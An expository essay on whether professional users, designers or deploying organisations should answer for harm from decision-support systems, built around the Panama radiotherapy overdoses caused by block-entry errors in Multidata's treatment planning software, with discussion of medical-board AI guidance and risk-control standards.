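# Who should answer for the limits of a decision-support system: its professional users or its designers

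## Decision support, documented limits and the Panama radiotherapy overdoses

A decision-support system is software that gives a person advice, or the result of a calculation, for a decision that the person formally makes. It might warn a pharmacist that two drugs interact, give a police officer a list of possible matches for a face, or calculate for a hospital physicist how many minutes a radiation beam should stay on. Many of these people hold a licence certifying that they can judge such matters, which matters in arguments about who should answer for bad advice.

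Every decision-support system works only within limits. Some concern the inputs, since a program may handle only a certain number of objects or values within a certain range. Some concern the population, since a risk score that researchers fitted to adults may not be valid for a child. Others concern the conditions of use, such as a rule that a second person must recalculate the result before anyone acts on it. A limit is documented when the supplier states it in the manual, on the label or in the terms of sale, so that nobody should rely on the system outside it. A limit that is only documented protects people only if the user remembers it when it applies. Designers can also build a limit into the program as a hard stop, which blocks an action until the user meets some condition.

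Three parties usually affect how the system works in practice. The professional user acts on the advice. The designer is the firm or team that builds and supplies the system, including its instructions and warnings. The deploying organisation, such as a hospital or a police force, buys the system and sets the conditions in which staff use it, such as working hours, training, staffing levels and checks. Safety engineers use the term "use error" for an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the designer did not intend, whoever was at fault. Foreseeable misuse is a departure from the instructions that the designer could reasonably have expected. An organisation relies on human oversight when it expects a person to notice, correct or stop a system's errors.

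People disagree about who is responsible when a professional works outside a documented limit, the software continues without a warning, and somebody gets hurt. Some blame the professional, who had the manual and should have checked. Others blame the designer, who let the program fail silently. Still others blame the hospital or agency that left an overworked person alone with the software.

### Four senses of responsibility

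Responsibility for an accident can mean at least four things, and people often switch between them. The first is having caused the harm. A person, a machine or a rule is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and by that test most accidents have several causes, some of them blameless. The second is deserving blame, which depends on what a person knew, what they ought to have known, and whether they had a fair chance to act otherwise. The third is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, which the law sometimes places on a party that did nothing wrong, such as an employer whose staff made a mistake. The fourth is the duty to prevent a recurrence, which falls on whoever has the power to change something.

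Suppose a nurse injects a drug from a vial that the pharmacy mislabelled. The nurse helped to cause the injury but deserves little blame for it, the hospital may well have to pay, and whoever prints the labels is best placed to prevent the next injury. In many bad arguments about software accidents, someone proves responsibility in one sense and then claims it in another. If a physicist's data entry caused an overdose, it is a separate question whether the physicist should go to prison, and another whether the designer should rewrite the program.

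### The fifth block

A radiotherapy accident in Panama shows how much the four can differ. The Instituto Oncológico Nacional (ION), Panama's only public radiotherapy centre, treated about 1,100 patients with radiation in 2000. For external treatment it used a cobalt-60 machine, which emits gamma rays at a known rate, so the dose depends on how long the beam stays on. The hospital's physicists calculated this time with RTP/2, a treatment planning system from Multidata Systems International, a small company in St. Louis, Missouri. Between August 2000 and March 2001, 28 patients received far more radiation than their doctors had prescribed.

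In May 2001 Panama's government asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help. The agency sent doctors and physicists, and published their findings that August as *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). An editorial note at the front excludes questions of responsibility, "legal or otherwise", for anybody's acts or omissions. The team therefore dealt with causes and prevention, and left blame and compensation to others.

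Radiotherapists place metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue. At the ION, a typical pelvic treatment used four fields, or beam directions (front, back and both sides), often with a block in each corner of the field. For some women who had had a hysterectomy, doctors added a fifth block over the scar. The part of the program that mapped the dose across the body accepted at most four blocks per field. Another part, which calculated the dose only to a single point, accepted more, so for a time the limit hardly mattered. The trouble began when one of the oncologists made a sensible request for dose maps of fields with five blocks.

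At first the physicists entered only the four largest blocks into the program but put all five in the beam. They knew that the program counted a little scattered radiation from tissue that the fifth block shaded, and that patients received a few per cent less than the prescribed dose as a result. This approach was fairly safe, but the staff thought it technically unsatisfactory, and in August 2000 they found another.

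Normally a physicist traced each block separately on a digitizing tablet, closed the outline, and entered the share of radiation that the block lets through (5 per cent at the ION). With the new method the physicist traced all the blocks as one shape, following their inner edges round the field in one loop and their outer edges in a second, and entered the 5 per cent once. The program treated the two loops as a single block. One of the physicists, Olivia Saldaña, had consulted the manual and a doctor beforehand, and the screen showed a diagram that seemed to confirm the entry. "I thought I was home free," she recalls in *Can Software Kill?* (McCormick, 2004), a long piece of reporting on the accident.

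The method was also faster, so the physicists began to use it for pelvic fields with only four blocks. Borrás reviewed the patients' charts as a physicist for the Pan American Health Organization and joined the IAEA's team in Panama. Her paper *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006) mentions three overexposed patients who were treated with five blocks instead of four. Most of the 28 seem to have had no more blocks than the documented maximum.

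### Why the direction of the second loop mattered

Nobody had written the new procedure down, and staff did not always trace the loops the same way. They traced the two loops either in the same direction or in opposite directions. The IAEA team tried both methods on the hospital's system, using a square field of 15 by 15 centimetres with a block in each corner.

Depth dose is the dose at a given depth as a fraction of the maximum dose, which for this beam lies half a centimetre below the surface. Blocks in the corners should hardly change it along the middle of the beam. When the team entered the four blocks one by one, the dose map along the middle looked almost the same as for an open field. When they entered the blocks as two loops in opposite directions, it again looked normal, apart from a slight distortion at one edge. With two loops in the same direction, the calculated dose fell steeply,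 and at a depth of 10 centimetres it was half what it should have been.

Geometry explains part of this. The blocks are like a frame around an open window, and one continuous line can trace both edges of the frame. If the line runs clockwise round the inner edge and anticlockwise round the outer edge, the two circuits round the window cancel. The window is then outside the line, as it should be, because nothing covers it. If both circuits run clockwise, the line goes round the window twice. A closed line that never crosses itself cannot do that, so this one must cross itself somewhere, and it no longer encloses a proper polygon. But a drawing of the edges looks the same in both cases, on paper or on a screen.

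The IAEA's team attributed the error to the direction of the loops. Multidata said that direction had no unexpected effect and blamed outlines that cross themselves, in a letter to its customers that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reprinted in a notice to hospitals (NRC, 2001). The two explanations largely agree for a continuous double loop, because running the second loop in the same direction as the first makes the outline cross itself.

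It is less clear how the program then handled a crossed outline. In April 2001 the hospital called in experts from the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, who could not fully explain it but suspected that the calculation left out scattered radiation. Tissue deep in the body receives part of its dose straight from the source and part from radiation that the surrounding tissue deflects. If a program treats the open window as though a block covered it, it omits much of the scattered dose, and the calculated dose falls too fast with depth. Two of the IAEA's experiments fit that suspicion. In one, a double loop around a tiny corner block, which should have made no difference at the centre, distorted the result as badly as four large blocks did. In the other, the team varied the entries and found that how steeply the calculated dose fell depended on the percentage assigned to the block and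 hardly at all on the block's size or shape.

The first of those experiments used only one small block, well within the manual's limit of four. A user could therefore stay within that limit and still get a treatment time that was wrong by a factor of two.

### The check that nobody made

Physicists can calculate the dose from one field by hand. They multiply the machine's dose rate $R$ by a correction for field size $F$, the depth dose $P$, the share of radiation that passes the tray holding the blocks $T$, and the time in minutes $t$:

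$$D = R \times F \times P \times T \times t$$

The IAEA team did this for every affected patient, with the treatment times from the charts. For patient 12, the front field had a dose rate of 1.83 gray per minute (the gray, Gy, is the unit of absorbed dose), a field-size factor of 1.05, a depth dose of 0.58 at 10 centimetres, a tray factor of 0.982 and a time of 1.06 minutes:

$$1.83 \times 1.05 \times 0.58 \times 0.982 \times 1.06 \approx 1.16 \text{ Gy}$$

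The team's table lists 1.15 Gy, and the small difference comes from rounding in the printed factors. The back field added 1.15 Gy and the two side fields 0.57 and 0.52 Gy, for a total of 3.40 Gy per session. According to Borrás, doctors at the hospital prescribed between 1.8 and 2 Gy per session. Patient 12 had twenty sessions at the higher dose.

The same formula shows how the error in the depth dose became an error in treatment time. A planning program starts from the dose the doctor wants and solves for the number of minutes needed to deliver it.

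$$t = \frac{D}{R \times F \times P \times T}$$

Because $P$ is in the denominator, a depth dose of 0.29 instead of 0.58 doubles $t$. If the program had used exactly half the true value for this field, the correct time would have been 0.53 minutes instead of 1.06. Times in real plans did not all exactly double, because the plans combined fields at several depths and some fields had no blocks. Borrás prints one plan, for a rectal tumour, in which the loop method gave a time of 1.01 minutes and entering the blocks separately gave 0.50.

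A physicist with a pocket calculator could have done this multiplication in a few minutes, using figures already on the chart. Even a quick comparison with other patients' charts might have been enough. The IAEA's team looked at ten other patients with prostate or cervical cancer from roughly the same period and found that most of their fields took between 0.5 and 0.8 minutes. Patient 12's front field, scaled down to a 2 Gy session, comes to about 0.62 minutes.

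The case for checking is very strong here, because the check was easy, standard and decisive, and the manual's instructions included it. But that doesn't explain why physicists who double-checked many other things did not make this check.

### The manual and the screen

Multidata opened its manual with a disclaimer that described the product as a "DECISION SUPPORT SYSTEM". It told readers that "it is the responsibility of the user to validate any RESULTS" and asked them to verify the output independently before using it in a treatment decision. The designer's position was clearly that professionals should validate the results because they make the decision, with the software as support.

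The IAEA team then searched the rest of the manual for passages that could teach a physicist how to enter blocks. The manual gave the limit of up to four blocks of 32 points per beam and included an instruction to press the enter key to close a contour, but it did not explain how to trace the contours. In a different section, on methods of computation, the company explained that the program treats each block as a separate outline, from which a careful reader could infer that several blocks should not be traced together. The company also remarked nearby that the direction in which the user traces an outline makes no difference to the calculation. This was presumably true for a single simple outline, but it was misleading for anyone about to trace a double loop, because it suggests that direction can be ignored.

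Experts disagree about how clearly the manual explained how to digitize blocks. Borrás reports that it instructed users to digitize one block at a time, up to four, and she calls the accident a violation of the instructions, though she adds that a good program would have alerted the user. McCormick reports that the Houston team found nothing in the manual on how to digitize blocks or on procedures to avoid. The IAEA's experts, whose view was closer to the Houston team's, questioned whether the instructions were clear enough and noted that the manual had too few illustrations and no specific warning against other ways of entering the data.

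Their reading is more convincing, mainly because of Multidata's own letter to customers of 10 August 2001, which the NRC reprinted. The company wrote that exceeding the limit on the number of blocks had no unexpected effect on the calculation, and that the danger came only from an outline that crossed itself. If that is right, the rule that the physicists had most plainly set out to get round was harmless to break, and no explicit warning about the condition that did the damage appeared until after patients had died. A professional can fairly be expected to know a documented limit, but it is harder to say what she should have known about one she had to piece together from two sections of a manual. The general duty to validate still covered this case, but a disclaimer about every result doesn't help users decide what to check first.

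The program accepted several ways of entering the blocks and gave no warning when a user strayed from the intended one. After a wrong entry, it drew the blocks in the right positions, just as it did after a correct one. In its August letter, Multidata described the one visible sign of the fault, a solid line joining two block icons in the cross-section view. Multidata conceded in the same letter that the line also appears with some properly entered blocks, so even a physicist who noticed it could not have relied on it as a warning.

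The program enforced its limit of four shielding blocks but relied on users to follow the documented rule that each block be entered as a separate outline. When a doctor asked for more than four blocks, the physicists got around the limit by entering several blocks as a single outline, which the program did not prevent.

### Seven months at the hospital

In November 2000, about three months after the change, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists went through the charts and found nothing wrong. According to the IAEA, two people at the hospital routinely checked and signed each chart, but only to see whether its figures matched the prescription and the printout. Neither checked whether the computer's treatment time was right. The staff assumed it was, which looks much like automation bias, the tendency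 to accept automated advice, or overlook problems it doesn't flag, despite contrary evidence.

More patients fell ill in December. The physicists began a systematic search in February. Saldaña told the prosecutor that on 2 March 2001, while calculating doses for two patients with similar treatment areas and depths, she saw that the program had given them very different treatment times. The hospital then measured the dose in a tank of water and confirmed the error.

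By then outside auditors had also inspected the department and missed the error. They tested the planning system in February 2001, while the overdoses were still going on. They planned a treatment with one shielding block, measured the dose in water, and found it within about 2 per cent of the prescription. Nobody told them about the new method of entry, and since the hospital had no written procedures, no document recorded the change. The department had quality control for the cobalt unit, which passed its calibration checks throughout, but none for the program that calculated treatment times.

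Working conditions help explain this but do not fully excuse it. The machine ran from six in the morning until nine at night and treated some 70 to 80 patients a day, many of them in the evening with only a technologist present. Saldaña said there were more than 100 patients a day, and told McCormick that after two of the five physicists had left, the other three sometimes worked sixteen hours a day. Planning and irradiation took place at one site and clinical follow-up at another, usually with a different oncologist. In a 1997 report, the staff had warned of overexposures through human error unless conditions improved. They had also asked the hospital to arrange maintenance for the Multidata software, but it never bought a maintenance contract. The radiation regulator had been asking for the department's quality assurance manuals since 1997, and in October 2000, two months into the overdoses,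 it began disciplinary proceedings against the hospital.

The IAEA's experts thought that a heavy workload can make staff work mechanically and overlook signs of trouble. They first recommended that the hospital include the planning system in its quality programme, recalculate treatment times by hand, write down its procedures and test every change before use. They also observed that nobody had asked the manufacturer for advice about the fifth block. A telephone call might have ended the problem in August 2000, but given what inspectors later found in the company's complaint files, it is uncertain what the physicists would have been told.

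In one case, the error in an unchecked treatment time was repeated at a second clinic. A man with prostate cancer broke off treatment after six sessions in November 2000 because of intestinal complications and went to a private clinic. The physicist there, who also worked at the ION, took the old treatment time and adjusted it for the difference in dose rate between the two machines, which carried the error over in full. The IAEA had recorded a dose of about 19 Gy because the man had left early. Borrás calculated that he had received 93 Gy, against a prescribed 65 Gy.

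The number of deaths grew for years after the first reports, and figures from different dates are easy to confuse.

| Date of the count | Deaths among the 28 patients | Deaths put down to radiation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2001 | 8 | at least 5, probably | IAEA |
| May 2002 | 17 | 13, from rectal complications | Borrás |
| June 2004 | 21 | 17 | Borrás |
| August 2005 | 23 | at least 18 | Borrás |

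The IAEA's doctors attributed one of the other three deaths in the first count to cancer and lacked the information to judge the remaining two. Most of the injuries were to the bowel. The team expected about three quarters of the twenty patients then alive to develop serious complications.

### Multidata's defence and the FDA's findings

Multidata (2001) responded in a press release of 14 June that its manual clearly specified the limit on blocks and recommended that users verify results by measurement. It said that staff in Panama had entered data in a way that appeared to exceed the limit, and that attempts to "fool" the system could produce misleading results. The company cited Panamanian officials who had blamed human error, and added that it could not reproduce the problem with its current software. In its first letter to customers, on 22 June, the company told them to follow the manual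 and check every patient's dose independently.

Multidata's tone had shifted a little by its August letter, eight weeks after the press release. The company acknowledged that its program accepted improper outlines and that these could raise treatment times by 50 to 500 per cent. It wrote that it shared the concern that the program had permitted such an entry, and that it had already developed and was testing a filter to reject any outline that was not a true polygon. Multidata still did not concede blame, but it accepted a duty to prevent a recurrence, using the kind of hard stop that the physicists had needed a year earlier.

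In interviews with McCormick, Mick Conley, the company's general business manager, argued that the system had calculated the correct dose for the input it was given, and that the staff would have found an unexpected result if they had checked. He was plainly right about the checking. But the dose was correct only in that it followed from an outline that makes no physical sense, and the program had given no sign that it was using such an outline.

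In an early statement, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, listed three contributing factors: the hospital's failure to verify plans, the way staff entered the blocks, and the way the software interpreted them. FDA inspectors who visited Multidata between May and September 2001 found that the company had received at least six complaints about calculation errors with certain block shapes. By 1 June 2001 it had no record of having analysed any of them. The inspectors also wrote that Multidata had known of the failure since at least September 1992, before the hospital in Panama installed the program in 1993.

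Conley called the FDA's conclusion wrong and denied any link between earlier inspections and the accident. But McCormick found, in documents released under the US freedom of information law, that the FDA had criticised Multidata's testing and complaint handling in 1993, 1995 and 1998. The company's president admitted that it had never replied to the 1998 warning letter. If the inspectors were right about the complaints, Multidata cannot argue that nobody could have foreseen such an entry, because other customers had already reported trouble with block shapes. Once the company tried to produce the filter, it took a few months at most.

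In May 2003 Multidata signed a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, which barred it from making or selling radiotherapy software in the United States until it had corrected its methods. The decree still allowed it to export. The Houston team had judged the hospital staff more favourably than anyone else had. It concluded that the event was not foreseeable and commended the staff for finding the cause quickly.

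### The courts

Panama's prosecutor charged three physicists with second-degree murder, and their trial opened on 18 May 2004. A deputy prosecutor told McCormick that the physicists had introduced changes into the software. In fact they had only entered data that the program accepted, without altering its code. On 18 November 2004 the court acquitted one physicist and convicted the other two, including Saldaña, of involuntary manslaughter, citing "imprudence" in the way they had calculated the doses, according to the trade magazine Baseline. Each received four years in prison. The court also barred them from their profession, for at least four years according to Panamanian press reports cited by Baseline, or for seven according to Borrás. Borrás wrote in 2006 that both had begun an appeal.

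The prosecutor charged neither the hospital nor any of its five oncologists. Borrás finds this hard to reconcile with international safety standards, which make medical exposures the responsibility of the practitioner who prescribes or delivers the dose. Conley was not surprised by the verdict and told Baseline he thought the physicists had been negligent.

Borrás's figures make it hard to infer degrees of guilt from the outcome. Staff used the single-outline shortcut for 56 patients. For 28 of them, the loops ran in the same direction, and doses were on average 65 per cent too high. For the other 28, the loops ran in opposite directions, and the average error was 6 per cent. The physicists had taken the same liberty with the program and skipped the same check in both groups. If the charge is imprudence, they were as imprudent with the patients who came to little harm as with those who died.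 Their conduct caused overdoses in only one group, and a patient's group depended on the direction in which the second loop was drawn, which nobody at the time thought important.

The families' claims for compensation made no progress for a long time. They sued Multidata in Missouri and in Panama. A Panamanian judge dismissed their suit in April 2003 because they had filed in two countries at once, and a Missouri judge dismissed the other in January 2004 because the case belonged in Panama, where the families could also sue the hospital. Neither court had weighed the software's role against its users' conduct. The choice of country could greatly affect any compensation, since liability rules differ between countries and awards in Panama tend to be low. Even if the families had won in the United States, Multidata might not have been able to pay. A defence lawyer's estimate for McCormick implied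 damages of $14 million to $28 million, while the company had annual sales of about $2 million and fewer than fifteen employees. Saldaña, who earned $585 a month, had even less to pay with.

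## The case for holding professional users responsible

Multidata had an obvious interest in arguing that its program only supported a decision and that the physicists should have checked the result. But others with no product to sell make the same argument, including several bodies that license and discipline doctors.

1. Society licenses professionals to judge. A doctor or a physicist trains for years, passes examinations and accepts a duty to patients, and in return may make decisions that other people may not. Whoever takes up that authority is responsible for how they use it, whatever tools they use.
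2. Only the professional sees the individual case. The designer finished the program before this patient fell ill and knows nothing of her earlier operations or her wishes.
3. No designer can foresee every use. Hospitals differ and medical practice changes, so somebody on the spot has to notice when a tool does not fit.
4. A stated limit lets a competent person work safely. Doctors observe the maximum dose of a drug every day, although nothing physically stops them from exceeding it.
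5. Professionals who can blame the software have less reason to check it, and they are often the last people who could stop an error before it reaches a patient.
6. Patients and clients need the professional's discretion. A designer who treats experts as incapable will build systems that decide for them, and people with unusual problems will then get the usual answer.

The conclusion is that a professional who acts on a system's advice should answer for the harm if the advice was wrong.

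Several of these premises are empirical. Only studies of professionals at work can settle whether licensed people notice wrong advice, whether stated limits keep them safe, and whether the threat of blame makes them check more. How much discretion patients need is partly a question of values. Few people dispute that designers cannot foresee everything, but it is less clear what follows from that.

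### Who holds this view

In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023), the University of Bristol ethicists Smith, Birchley and Ives reject the argument but state its core fairly. The argument is that the clinician in charge gathers advice from colleagues and computers, weighs it and decides. Spotting errors in that advice is part of the job, so a clinician who misses one is responsible. They also quote an unnamed IBM consultant who said that Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked treatment options for cancer patients, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do" and only made recommendations.

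The most detailed statement from regulators is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors in the United States. Delegates from 70 boards adopted it in April 2024. It states that the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for any harm. A doctor who follows a system's recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so, and one who departs from it should record why. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well, and by that standard the physicists in Panama also failed the patients who came to little harm.

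The guidance is not binding, as a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra notes, but the boards behind it can discipline doctors, and some have adopted its language. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025) announced that it would continue to hold its licensees responsible for the care they provide, with or without AI. In March 2026 the Medical Council of New Zealand, the country's regulator, similarly told doctors in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* that they remain responsible for all their clinical decisions and should satisfy themselves that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, but "always under human accountability", wording it adopted in Porto in 2025.

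These bodies claim less than Multidata did. The UK's General Medical Council makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI, but in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* it also expects developers and employers who created, tested or updated a system to remain responsible for that work. The FSMB wants hospitals that select AI tools to train doctors in them, share reports on how well the tools perform and review them regularly. It explains that it emphasises the doctor partly because state boards regulate licensed physicians and have no power over tools. A board decides whether a doctor may keep practising and leaves courts to decide who pays. A statement that the clinician remains responsible is therefore weak evidence that the designer is not.

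The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US association of doctors, is more reluctant to accept the conclusion that professional users should be responsible. Its chief executive, John Whyte, agreed that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" when the association adopted new policies in June 2026, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). But in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, published in November 2024, the association said it had "strongly opposed" new liability for doctors who use AI. Its standing policy assigns liability to whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and avert harm, as reprinted by Tyroch (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution she proposed to one of the AMA's sections. The AMA can consistently defend doctors' authority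 while opposing new liability for them if liability should follow knowledge and control, because a doctor can have the final say and still know less about a system's faults than the firm that built it.

In *What does it mean to provide decision support*, the decision analysts Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) asked how to support an expert without infringing on her competence and responsibility. Some of them had worked with the public hospitals of Lyon, where they observed endocrinologists and analysed more than 12,000 event logs from routine consultations. The doctors' choices, such as what to prescribe, depended heavily on the patient data they had gathered so far. The team therefore favoured "adjustive" support, in which the system finds the data a doctor needs and leaves the diagnosis to her.

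They recommend this only where doctors are already competent. They see a place for guideline-based systems where medical training is poor, and for machine learning where it clearly outperforms every human, as it may in detecting some eye diseases. They also deny that physicians can be solely responsible for catching a system's errors. So they accept the premise about discretion but reject the conclusion, which suggests that the premise supports the conclusion less strongly than the argument needs.

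### Advice that a professional can check

The argument is much stronger for some kinds of advice than for others, depending mainly on whether the user can check the advice independently with reasonable effort. The user needs a way to reach the answer without the system, and the information and skill to use it. The effort must be small compared with the harm an error could do, and a mismatch between the two answers must be a clear sign that something is wrong.

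A radiation dose meets all these conditions, as the hand calculation for patient 12 showed. The multiplication would have exposed a doubled treatment time whatever the cause, so the physicists in Panama did not need to understand how the program handled crossed outlines, or even know that they had broken a rule. They can be excused for not guessing the fault, but not knowing about it is a poor excuse for skipping the check.

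A user can sometimes check advice without being able to reproduce it. A police officer cannot retrace how a program matched a face in a video to a photograph, but she can find out whether the man in the photograph was in another city that day. The premise about competence holds here because the licence or badge certifies the skill needed for such a check, and the premise about the individual case holds because the officer has access to facts that the designer never had.

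### Advice that a professional cannot check

Suppose a hospital system gives a patient a 12 per cent risk of deteriorating overnight, and neither the system nor its manual explains how it arrived at the figure. The doctor cannot check the figure by redoing the calculation. The patient's outcome will not show whether the figure was accurate either, since even if it was, about one in eight such patients will deteriorate and the rest will not. The hospital or the designer could check the records of a thousand patients who received that score to see whether roughly 120 of them deteriorated, but a doctor cannot make that check with one patient.

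Smith and colleagues add that a doctor can question a colleague about their reasoning but cannot question an opaque system. Hospitals also buy such systems to detect what doctors miss, so when a system's output conflicts with a doctor's judgment, either may be wrong.

Some invented figures show how awkward this is. Say that a doctor answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly in 80 per cent of cases and the system in 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The system will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8, so the chance that the system is right when they disagree is

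$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

If the user always overrules the system, she will be wrong in more than two thirds of the disagreements. If she always defers to it, she will do better on average but will catch none of its errors. To catch them, she would have to identify the 8 of the 26 disagreements in which the system is wrong, and nothing on the screen helps her do that.

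Knowledge that the system lacks might help a professional judge its advice. A doctor who sees that somebody typed in the wrong age, or that the patient is a child and the score was meant for adults, has a good reason to disregard the score. Even when the advice is opaque, she can check the inputs and whether the patient falls within the documented limits. It is fair to expect this of her if the designer has stated those limits clearly, but not to expect her to recognise a wrong score for an ordinary patient with correct inputs.

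The FSMB recognized this difficulty and chose not to forbid "black box" tools. Instead, it asks doctors for a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its output, and of why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. A doctor can often explain why she followed the output, for example by pointing to a trial of the system on similar patients. But if nobody can trace how the system reached it, her account of that process will be a guess, and a plausible guess may reassure people without catching any errors.

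Another way to rescue the argument is to restrict who may use the tools. In its *Draft Statement on Using AI in Patient Care*, the Medical Council of New Zealand told doctors to use AI only for work they are competent to do without it. The AMA policy that Tyroch reprints likewise defines a "qualified human" as a licensed physician able to provide the same service unaided. Such rules make the premise about competence true and make much of the advice checkable. But they also give up much of the benefit, because they exclude systems that do what the professional can't. Checking advice by repeating the work also takes time.

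The argument for holding professional users responsible applies only when a professional looks at the individual decision, and some systems are already moving beyond that arrangement. In Utah, the company Doctronic obtained authority under a pilot project for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) sets out the federation's plans to reassess its 2024 policy, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor.

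Smith and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if a system can adequately explain its advice. They doubt that complex systems ever will, since a full explanation may be more than any user can absorb. Sometimes, though, the only reason a user can't check the advice is that a designer chose not to display the inputs or intermediate results, and the designer is then partly responsible for the user's inability to check it.

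### Foresight, motive and discretion

No designer can foresee every use, but what matters in a particular accident is whether the designer could have foreseen that kind of error. If the FDA's inspectors were right, earlier complaints had given Multidata the chance to do so. Smith and colleagues borrow two conditions for holding someone responsible after the event: the person was free to act otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They apply these conditions mainly to software companies, but the conditions suit users equally well. A physicist can foresee that an unchecked plan may contain a gross error and can prevent it, whereas a doctor with an opaque score can foresee only that some scores are wrong, without knowing which.

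People plausibly take more care when they will have to answer for the result, but the same reasoning applies to designers. Smith and colleagues argue that if clinicians answer for every error, companies have little incentive to make a system safer than it must be to sell, and no professional regulator can strike a software company off a register. Holding a designer responsible does not require excusing the user, since both can be at fault for the same accident. The threat of blame improves checking only where doctors have a way to check, and elsewhere it may simply put them off useful systems.

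The accident in Panama partly supports the premise about discretion, because the program's limit of four blocks got in the way of a reasonable medical request. But the filter that Multidata later developed against crossed outlines removes no option a doctor could want. Designers who respect professional judgement should be careful with hard stops on clinical choices, but they can still reject input that makes no physical sense.

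### No warning, no time, no choice

Those who hold professional users responsible can argue that professionals should know a tool's limits without being reminded when they matter, just as surgeons are expected to know where the arteries are. The FSMB expects doctors to know about a tool's design, training data and outputs, and American courts accept a related idea in the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient. The argument succeeds when users can check the advice, because their standing duty to check it does not depend on any particular warning. It is weaker when a limit appears only in the manual and nothing on the screen shows that a user has crossed it. The AMA's policy is that doctors should not be liable for a system's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its safety or quality. How often professionals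 do know is an empirical question.

Lack of time is a more serious objection. Defenders can answer that a professional who cannot work safely must slow down, refuse or complain, and that spending a few minutes on a check is minor compared with a fatal overdose. The staff in Panama did complain, years before the accident, though they could also have found a few minutes to check each plan. But Richard and colleagues point out that checking a system's advice is extra work, and a hospital that buys a system to save time may leave staff no time to check it.

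The FSMB has become more sympathetic to doctors under pressure. In May 2026 it approved a report on corporate control of medicine, summarised in *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence* by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The federation now treats limits on time or patient numbers as improper interference if they prevent adequate care. It also suggests that enforcement should target those who impose such conditions, without placing "sole or disproportionate responsibility" on employed physicians. The report concerns business arrangements, not AI, and the FSMB still lists its 2024 AI policy among its official policies. But a doctor with no time to check a computer's advice seems to deserve the same consideration as one whose employer leaves her no time to examine patients properly.

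Another objection is that many users never chose the system, while the FSMB ties responsibility to the moment when a physician "chooses to use AI". The reply is that even an employee who had no say in the purchase can decide whether to act on each recommendation. Smith and colleagues describe how narrow that freedom can become, using an example in which a national body endorses a system, the hospital buys it, the doctor's insurer expects her to use it, and the patient asks for it. Where a mandate prevents anyone from reducing the risk, the AMA would assign all applicable liability to whoever issued the mandate.

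The pressure on professionals may grow as systems improve. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) use the term "professional exigibility" for what one can reasonably demand of a professional, and ask at what point doctors ought to consider a validated and accessible AI tool. After that point, a doctor who ignores the tool may have to justify herself as much as one who follows it. They also argue that meaningful oversight requires competence and independence from the system, not just a person's presence. An employee who must use a system and cannot check its advice lacks that independence, even if she signs the decision.

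## The case for holding designers and deploying organisations responsible

People who would hold the designer responsible argue that the designer was better placed than the user to prevent the harm. The designer wrote and tested the program and receives the complaints when it goes wrong, so it knows how the program fails, or could find out. It can correct a fault once for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to learn of the fault and remember it. And because many customers make the same mistakes, the designer can often predict a mistake without seeing the patient.

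This argument holds even if users are careful. Suppose a physicist makes a certain slip once in 50,000 treatment plans. At 500 plans a year, she will probably never make it in her career. But if the designer's customers together produce 500,000 plans a year, the designer should expect the slip about ten times a year.

European medical device law follows similar reasoning. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to estimate a device's risks in "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as in its intended use. They must reduce the risks of use error, taking account of users' training and surroundings, and revise their estimates as reports come in after sale. Manufacturers therefore still have duties when a user departs from the manual. The regulation came too late to apply to Multidata in 2000, and it does not cover software outside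 medicine, such as face matching for the police.

### Why the manual comes last

Manufacturers of medical devices usually manage risk according to ISO 14971, an international standard whose third edition appeared in December 2019. The standard ranks ways to control a risk, and the EU regulation sets the same order of priority. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a short guide from BSI, the British standards body, gives examples of each. The last column of the table below applies the ranking to the accident in Panama.

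| Rank | Kind of measure | Examples from BSI | Possible equivalent in Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design, which removes the hazard | A single-use device that nobody can reuse; high-voltage parts that nobody can touch | The program rejects any outline that crosses itself |
| 2 | Protective measures | Covers, barriers, lead screens, alarms | The program recalculates each treatment time by a simpler method and sounds an alarm if the two differ widely |
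| 3 | Information for safety | Warnings, instructions, training | The manual tells physicists to trace each block separately, and why |

A manufacturer has to start at the top of the order and may move down only to deal with the risk that remains. The order reflects how much must still go right after the device leaves the factory. A program that rejects crossed outlines does so even when the physicist using it is in her sixteenth hour of work. An alarm works only if somebody responds to it. A warning in a manual protects a patient only if the user has read it, remembers it months later, recognises that it applies to the current case, and has time to act on it. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the warning would work in only about 66 per cent of cases, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

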